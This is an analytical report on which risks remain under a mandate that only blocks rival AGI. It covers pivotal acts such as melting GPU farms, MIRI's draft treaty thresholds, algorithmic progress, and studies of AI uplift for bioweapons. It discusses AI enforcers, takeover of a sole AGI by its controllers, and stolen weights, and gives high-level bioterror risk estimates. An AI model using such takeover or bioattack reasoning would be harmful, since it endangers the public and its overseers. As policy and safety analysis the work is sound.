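# Risks Left Open by a Mandate That Only Blocks Rival AGI

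## What an order that only blocks rival AGI does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, though researchers set the threshold differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the same cognitive tests that people take. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, reserves the term for systems that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human specialists. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks.

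Some researchers expect that a superintelligence nobody knows how to control would cause human extinction. One careful developer cannot remove that danger alone, because a less careful one may build such a system soon afterwards. Some therefore propose that the first safe AGI, or an authority using it, should stop everyone else. The narrowest version of this proposal is an anti-rival mandate, an instruction to prevent anyone else from building or running an AGI and do nothing else. Those who favour this version mostly hope that an AI with a single task is safer to build than an AI with many.

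The enforcer is the permitted AGI that carries out the mandate, together with any institution around it. Its controllers are the people or governments that can instruct it, change it or switch it off. The mandate also needs a threshold above which it forbids an AI system. Its drafters can base the threshold on what a system can do, which is what matters but is hard to measure in advance. Or they can base it on how much computation went into training the system, which inspectors can check more easily because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Any system below the threshold is sub-threshold AI and stays legal.

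Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would call a successful order of this kind a pivotal act. A pivotal act is an action, usually one using powerful AI, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. Curing cancer would not qualify, because the race to build AGI would continue unchanged.

An enforcer that no rival can overturn also comes close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can put down any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The enforcer needs the power to put down threats, at least where AI is concerned, but under the mandate it must leave taxes and territory alone. Bostrom allowed for this kind of singleton,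 writing that a superintelligent one might go almost unnoticed in daily life and merely enforce certain background conditions. But he thought the concept useful because every singleton can solve global coordination problems, among which he listed arms races with weapons that do not exist yet. An enforcer under an anti-rival mandate solves one of the problems he listed and leaves the others, even those it would have the power to solve.

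### Melting the GPU farms

The clearest published version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on AI alignment. In online discussions in 2021, he imagined an AI that deploys nanomachines, which are molecule-scale devices, across the Earth's whole surface. The nanomachines melt all GPU farms, which house the chips used to train and run most AI. They then stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU.

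The lasting prevention matters more than melting the GPUs. Another participant had proposed a nuclear strike on every chip factory in the world, but Yudkowsky did not count that as pivotal. Within a generation, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved enough to build AGI with the old GPUs, and the world would be back in the same position. A prohibition that stays in force suspends AGI development until someone lifts it. It does not solve the alignment problem by itself, but it gives people time to work on alignment without a race and to think about what they want from more powerful AI.

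Yudkowsky calls his example of burning all GPUs unrealistic. Nanomachines that hunt for GPUs in the open air, among bacteria, people and vital infrastructure, would pose a huge alignment problem, larger than the one posed by the easiest pivotal act he could see. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power required, and as a way to test alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He also has a political reason for using it, since he thinks any act strong enough lies far outside what respectable politics will discuss. In the debate around *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by Andrew Critch that looks for an alternative to a single decisive act, Yudkowsky explained that he said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. A vaguer description would make a plan sound milder without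 letting readers judge whether it was.

Participants in the 2021 discussions raised practical doubts about whether the ban would hold. Ordinary processors can do much of the computing that GPUs do. Chip designers could study the nanomachines to learn which features they detect, then build an AI chip without those features. Volunteers could spread a computation over thousands of home machines. One reply was that a group with such an enforcer could keep making further moves. That is probably right, but each move would interfere more with ordinary life. Even if the ban held perfectly, it would not prevent the harms that a narrow mandate leaves open.

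In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argued that no weak act is pivotal, meaning that a weak and harmless AI could not stop other developers from building dangerous AGI. GPUs are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, so he guessed that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If modest abilities were enough to stop them, he argued, people could do it today without AI. They cannot, because the other developers do not want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who might try to make them. His example of a weak act was releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments, which would be pleasant but would not delay the other developers. He concluded that any AI able to stop them is strong enough to kill everybody if its design fails.

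The argument is convincing for one team acting against the rest of the world. It is weaker for governments acting together, since they can close a data centre with inspectors and a court order. Yudkowsky also considered joint restraint and objected that it only buys time unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide, which a treaty could try to arrange.

If Yudkowsky is right about the power required, though, an anti-rival mandate is narrow only in what it instructs the AGI to do, and the AGI itself must be broadly capable. He conceded this when a critic predicted that the nearest government would confiscate the AGI and turn it to other goals. Nanomachines that could find and melt every GPU farm, he agreed, could melt other things with little extra difficulty.

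### A ban with no permitted AGI

By 2024 MIRI itself was hoping governments would act. The leading answer in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* was worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to find a safer way forward, such as enhancing human intelligence. In November 2025 the institute's technical governance team proposed terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above a set amount of computation, track AI chips from the factory onwards, and gather all but small clusters of them into monitored facilities. It would also answer the objection about software by restricting research that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation.

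People enforce the order. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the signatories can begin with trade restrictions and visa bans and, in an emergency, may go as far as narrow cyber or military operations against a facility that is developing superintelligence. A companion text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, bars every party from developing or deploying superintelligence by any means. It defines superintelligence as any AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since no inspector could safely test for that ability, anyone who trains an AI beyond the draft's limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

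Under these terms, no one is permitted to have an AGI, including the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want progress to stop before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario written as a recommendation, also relies on the American and Chinese governments, which act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The Forethought note proposes an international project with a monopoly on AGI, whose members would ban frontier training everywhere else. The project is broader than an anti-rival mandate because it would also put AGI to beneficial use and eventually build superintelligence. Much of its design guards against one of the project's controllers taking over. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement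 of two-thirds of the founding members. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The AGI's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, would be encrypted and stored in parts in different countries. The MIRI treaty doesn't need these safeguards because it leaves no AGI for anyone to seize.

A universal ban therefore avoids one risk of permitting an AGI, with two qualifications. First, governments would still gain power from centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of AI researchers, and Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian could misuse all of these. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. Second, the ban is temporary. One possible condition they name for lifting it is the creation of a globally monitored AI project. Once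 that project succeeds, the world would have a permitted AGI and would face the question of who controls it.

The treaty lets people keep the AI they already have. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same proposal, keeps it legal to run existing systems on the ground that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers had already created catastrophically dangerous systems, running them would also require monitoring, either to detect prohibited workloads such as the development of biological weapons or to confirm that the chips run only approved models. A mandate concerned only with the number of AGIs has no provision for such monitoring.

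### Three ways past the mandate

A mandate that only blocks rival AGI does not prevent three kinds of harm. The first can come from AI below the mandate's threshold, whose users break no rule the enforcer upholds. The second can come from technologies other than AI. The third can come from the permitted system and its controllers, whom the mandate exempts by design.

| Example | Where it falls | Reason |
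|---|---|---|
| A small group plans the release of a virus with the help of a legal AI model | Below the threshold | The model is not an AGI |
| Criminals send legal AI agents into the network of a power company | Below the threshold | The agents are not AGIs, however many run at once |
| A government that obeys the ban uses legal AI to read every citizen's messages | Below the threshold | The ban covers building AGI, not surveillance |
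| A laboratory builds self-copying nanomachines with conventional software | Not AI | No AI system crosses any line |
| The controllers order the enforcer to disable another country's army | The permitted system and its controllers | The only AGI in the world is the legal one |
| Thieves copy the enforcer's weights and run them elsewhere | Caught by the mandate | The copy is a second AGI |

The theft is the only case in which the enforcer has orders to act. It might not find the copy in time, which is why the Forethought note calls for very strong information security. A coup looks similar from outside, but the order doesn't cover it. If a faction storms the data centre and takes command of the enforcer without copying it, the world still has exactly one AGI, so an order to block rivals gives the enforcer no reason to resist the faction.

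The risks are sorted by how the harm is caused rather than by the damage it does. If amateurs make a pandemic virus with a legal chatbot, the order doesn't apply because the chatbot is below its threshold. It also doesn't apply if trained biologists make the same virus without AI, since it covers only AI. The difference matters for remedies because lowering the threshold might have stopped the amateurs but would not have affected the biologists.

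How much AI the order leaves alone depends on where it sets the threshold, and the published proposals differ greatly. Yudkowsky's nanomachines would leave single GPUs intact, but most of today's large AI services would lose the hardware they run on. A ceiling on training computation would leave those services running, so a great deal of capable AI would remain from the first day of such a ban.

### Two levels of severity

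The harms also differ in how bad they could become, and two definitions help distinguish them. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. This follows Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which contrasts such outcomes with horrors that humanity could eventually recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), also by Bostrom, sets a lower threshold, civilizational devastation, which it defines as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He chose that threshold because he was asking what would justify drastic measures such as much heavier surveillance or global government, and he thought that people who dislike both could reasonably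 accept them to avoid destruction on that scale.

How complete a narrow mandate looks depends on whether one counts only extinction or also other permanent harms to humanity's future. Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks, novel biological weapons and police-state oppression among the dangers of advanced AI, and judge that humanity can probably survive them but would probably not survive a misaligned superintelligence. Someone who counts only extinction may conclude that blocking rival AGI removes nearly all the risk. But police-state oppression could also be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which includes the permanent blighting of our future even when people live through it. A ten-year dictatorship would not qualify, but a worldwide one that nobody could ever remove would, even if it killed few people and its economy grew every year.

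## How permitted AI can grow more dangerous under the ban

People could use AI that the mandate permits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and automated repression, and people can make that AI more capable without crossing the threshold.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic that computers carry out. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit the code and data beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone may carry out a smaller run without seeking approval.

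A matching rule on chips requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could easily finish a small run but would struggle to finish a forbidden one.

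The threshold of 10²⁴ operations is low by present standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. The draft leaves those models in use, partly because many are open-weight. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so no authority can recall them. The draft does restrict further training, allowing no more than 10²³ operations for modifying an old model.

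### What a ban would leave in use today

A ban that began in December 2026 would leave people with the models available then. The strongest public one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, set a record in November on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The length of task that models can handle better shows what they can do in practice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models can do tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours. The twelve-hour figure is the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Fable 5.2, succeeds half the time.

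Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work, and none yet met the standard it sets for staff, according to its *Our latest work*. A mandate against AGI would leave all six in use for that reason. But someone planning an attack needs only an AI that can do the steps they cannot do themselves.

Switching off the closed models would not help much either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026. A closed model had matched the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days earlier. Several earlier open-weight releases were two to six months behind at launch. So if every company shut down its servers tomorrow, people could still download a model roughly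 as capable as the best public model at the start of September, though the companies may have had something stronger in private by then.

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer GPU are a year or less behind the frontier. If that gap still holds, the owner of a good gaming computer can now run a model about as capable as the best models of late 2025.

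### Better algorithms

A training run of fixed size produces a more capable model each year, because developers improve model designs, training methods and data. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If the trend continued under the ban, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would after *t* years match a run of 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ operations at the start. After five years, it would match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about eighty times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Unmonitored runs would improve at the same rate. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which nobody has to report, would match a run at the 10²⁴ limit when the ban began.

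The threefold figure rounds up an estimate of 2.83 that Ho and colleagues made in 2024. Newer estimates are mostly higher and disagree widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many AI tests on one scale, has a median of about ten, but the individual results run from 2 to 400 and come with a warning that the method is quite unreliable. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

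| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What a legal 10²⁴ run matches after five years | Time until an unmonitored 10²² run matches the original limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁹ | 2 years |

All these estimates come from years when developers were also rapidly increasing the computation they used, which a ban would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One is the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A cap on computation might therefore slow progress in algorithms too.

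An experiment with very small models supports the same conclusion. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that maximum, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But the limit in the MIRI draft is 100,000 times larger than this maximum, which leaves room for many methods that only work well at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

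The upper rows of the table therefore look more likely than the lower ones, unless AI speeds up the research, which it may already be doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which reports the estimate, adds that METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the ban leaves such models running, they could keep improving the algorithms used in legal runs.

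An enforcer could respond by lowering the threshold every year. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do this immediately if delay would be a security risk, subject to approval within thirty days. But the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. If it fell threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to a single H100 after two and a half years, and to a fifteenth of an H100 after five, which is within reach of a home computer. Scher and colleagues expect even clusters of just under 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the threshold also does nothing about models that people have already trained.

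### The research ban

This is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would track researchers who have worked on these subjects, interview them and place auditors in some organisations. This is less hopeless than it sounds, because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. *The Closing Window* also concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research, but that limits on human researchers would achieve far less once AI can do the research itself.

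A mandate that only blocks rival AGI can include a ban on research. Better algorithms bring AGI closer, so an enforcer has a reason to suppress them even if blocking rival AGI is its only goal. The ban would also slow the growth of permitted AI as a side effect.

The ban's incidental protection against other dangers does not extend to specialised systems. The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, and its technical body may approve training above 10²⁴ operations for uses such as medical technology. This makes sense if the only concern is superintelligence, since a program that designs molecules will not take over the world, but such a program could still help someone design a harmful molecule.

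### Gains after training

Developers can also improve a model a great deal after its initial training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen data after initial training. But o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Anthropic has warned that limiting only initial training would encourage developers to rely more on this method. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting reinforcement learning as training.

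The ban sets no limit on how long a finished model may work on a problem. Today's reasoning models do better when they spend more computation on an answer, and this takes much less hardware than training. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a few. A ban on large training runs would also free chips, which their owners could use to run more copies of legal models for longer. The capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the past year by Epoch AI's count, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

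People can also get more out of the same model by connecting it to other software, such as a search engine, a program that runs the code it writes, or other copies of the model that check its work. None of this changes the model's parameters, so it does not count as training. The draft's definition of frontier methods explicitly excludes prompting, although the commentary would extend the research ban to better algorithms for running models. Someone would have to decide when an arrangement of prompts becomes a forbidden algorithm, and it is hard to see how inspectors would enforce that decision on a laptop.

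### Falling prices

As AI gets cheaper, more people can afford to use it this way. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

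*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a slower fall in prices. In its index, built from the posted prices of 3,208 models, the price of a given quality of AI roughly halved each year, but the cost per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so much more text to reach an answer. The results differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Their measure is the better guide to misuse, since an attacker with little money will look for the cheapest model that is good enough.

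Prices would probably fall more slowly under a ban. Much of the decline comes from newly trained models that match older ones at lower cost, and a strict cap would prevent some of them. Unless the ban also restricted research, developers could still find cheaper ways to match those older models with legal training runs.

### What each kind of ban leaves running

The drafters of a mandate can choose between several ways of stopping AGI, and their choice largely settles how much dangerous AI stays legal.

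| Method | What still runs on the first day | What can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy GPU clusters and prevent new ones | Models that fit on one GPU or on ordinary processors | Algorithms, tools and small models |
| Cap training and restrict research | Existing models, with all but small clusters under monitoring | Tools, specialised AI, and general algorithms where the research ban fails |
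| Cap training only | Existing models on existing chips | Algorithms, tools, prices, chips and time spent on each problem |

Destroying the clusters, as in Yudkowsky's example of melting GPU farms, removes more permitted AI than other ways of enforcing the ban. Without the large AI services, a hacker could no longer rent thousands of agents, and a police force would find it much harder to read a whole country's messages. But the single GPUs that Yudkowsky's version spares can already run models not far behind the frontier, and without limits on research, later models that fit on one GPU would be better.

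Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but decided against it. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. But the researchers think inspectors can track the chips well enough to do without that delay, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. This is a reasonable bargain for preventing superintelligence. It also leaves attackers and governments with nearly all the AI they have now, because the inspectors' main task is to tell training apart from ordinary use, and asking a legal model for help with a virus counts as ordinary use.

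A cap on training alone is the least restrictive method and leaves the most danger. It would not limit scientists' freedom or require most users to change anything, but it would let permitted AI improve in every way described above. Adding a research ban would slow that improvement without reducing the capabilities people already have when it takes effect. If today's models can already give a would-be attacker serious help, even a perfectly effective research ban would come too late to prevent it.

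## Biological weapons made with permitted AI

Researchers have tested AI's usefulness to an attacker most thoroughly in biology. They measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI's help than without it. The uplift is large on computer-based tasks. It was too small to detect in the largest public laboratory trial, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

### The obstacles and how far AI lowers them

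To deliberately start an epidemic, a person must know which virus would spread, obtain materials, make the virus in a laboratory and release it, while avoiding the police for months. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, rates choosing the virus and doing the laboratory work as hard, and obtaining the materials as moderately difficult. No single obstacle would stop every attacker, and many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing one obstacle raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can multiply it.

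AI helps most with knowledge. A chatbot can gather findings scattered across many papers, explain them to a beginner and answer follow-up questions. It can also help with planning and logistics. It helps less with hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge because people learn it by practice and rarely write it down. A chatbot cannot supply materials, although it might help a buyer avoid suspicion.

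Biologists disagree about how much protection attackers' lack of hands-on skill provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so it is risky to rely on attackers being inexperienced. The paper draws on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience. Automation may also lower this obstacle. Sequitur Research recently tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

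### Design tools that no definition of AGI covers

An attacker could also use biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model like this cannot write a letter or plan a budget, so it does not meet any definition of AGI, however good it becomes at biology.

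In August 2026, a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI, though not a chatbot, to design a synthetic virus unlike any in nature (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Bettelheim and Owens also describe a warning from researchers at six universities that current models can design viral genomes and forecast how pathogens evolve. Those researchers wrote that developers often release new biological models without even a basic safety assessment.

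Chatbots mainly let more people do what experts already do, while biological design tools could help experts make something worse than any known virus. For now, a shortage of data limits these tools. Companies are getting around it with private datasets, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Because data is the main constraint, a cap on training computation would do little to slow these tools' development.

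General models can also operate design tools for people who could not use them unaided. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes tests in which AI agents used protein design tools effectively, though not consistently. Since the MIRI draft allows for drug discovery and medical uses, developers who could no longer build larger general models would probably move some of their money and talent to specialised ones.

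### Two trials with different results

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which supplies they needed.

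The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through each procedure before failing.

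Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with a moderate benefit, or even a slight harm, but it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices who worked only on computers. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. The problems came from eight tests of biological knowledge and planning, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval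 2.63 to 6.87).

The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were small, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, which chatbots produce. Hong and colleagues scored living cells and finished viruses, which take more than good answers to make. If nine out of ten beginners fail at a step that needs hands-on skill, at least nine out of ten will fail overall, even with perfect advice on every other step.

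The novices in both studies also got less help from the models than they could have, or had trouble telling good advice from bad. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. In the laboratory study, AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day but lost confidence in the models over the eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

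Bad advice explains more of the laboratory result than it first seemed to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the chats and notebooks from the DNA task. The original trial had credited 56 AI users with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work had stopped the rest. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had therefore failed because their materials or method were wrong, before their laboratory skill could matter.

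The reanalysis also found that 2026 models avoid several serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made and cope better with badly written questions. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but such trials are slow. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026). By the time the results appear, developers have released better models.

The trial's result therefore gives little reassurance about a ban that starts now, since even a good gaming computer can probably run better AI than the participants had.

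### What forecasters expect

Trials measure what people can do with AI, but the risk also depends on how many would try and whether a released virus would spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests knowledge of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

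Most of the experts thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. AI has probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats. Some forecasts assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. No study described here has shown anything close to that, and the laboratory trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 could not give non-experts that much help.

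A later survey by the same institute suggests that experts still put the yearly risk below 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier, their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is loose because the two panels had different members, but forecasters seem to have found the virology test less alarming after AI had passed it than they had expected to.

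The later survey also asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI users and 12% of the others to finish the core tasks. Virologists overestimated the most, predicting 40% and 30%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the real figures, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

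The forecasters expected 7% of AI users to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. The forecast of 7% looks low if current models have stopped making the mistakes that made many participants fail in 2025.

### A model of the lone attacker

Righetti's report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, breaks the risk into steps to show which assumptions matter. It considers only attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. In its AI scenario, AI must enable another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and must also help people produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory.

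The model starts with about 150,000 people who have a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. It estimates how many could make a virus and subtracts those who would be caught or stopped. It then estimates how many of the rest would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

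| Step | Without the AI scenario | With the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs able to make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates able to do so | 1% | 11% |
| Others able to do so | 0.1% | 1% |
| Capable people whom nobody would stop | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Biology PhDs among them who would try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Graduates among them who would try | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
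| Others among them who would try | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Attacks that become epidemics | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Deaths if there is an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable are less likely to try than biologists. But science and engineering graduates still account for most of the added risk because there are so many of them. Since one attack in five becomes an epidemic, the estimates imply roughly one serious attempt every 20 years in the AI scenario, compared with one every 130 years otherwise.

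The totals are medians from a simulation that draws each number from a range, so multiplying the table's central figures gives a different answer. With AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 13%, and expected deaths from 1,200 to 305,000. Because these ranges are so lopsided, an average would be well above the median.

The least certain number is how many capable people would try. Bioterrorism has been so rare that past attacks are little help in estimating it, and if ten times as many people tried, the risk would be nearly ten times as high. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report estimated a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. They broadly supported Righetti's figures, but they were reviewing the same model and had the same limited evidence.

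The laboratory trial found no sign that mid-2025 models met the condition about making viruses. However, Righetti's estimate leaves out governments, larger terrorist groups, anthrax and wholly new dangers such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). It also assumes that attackers use known viruses, and would rise to 50,000 deaths a year if AI could help them find a new one.

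Even the upper estimate for a single epidemic, 10 million deaths, is less than 1% of the deaths needed to meet Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation. Only a much worse pathogen, or many releases at once, would reach that level.

### What Anthropic concludes about its newest models

Anthropic publishes a system card describing each new model's abilities and risks. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

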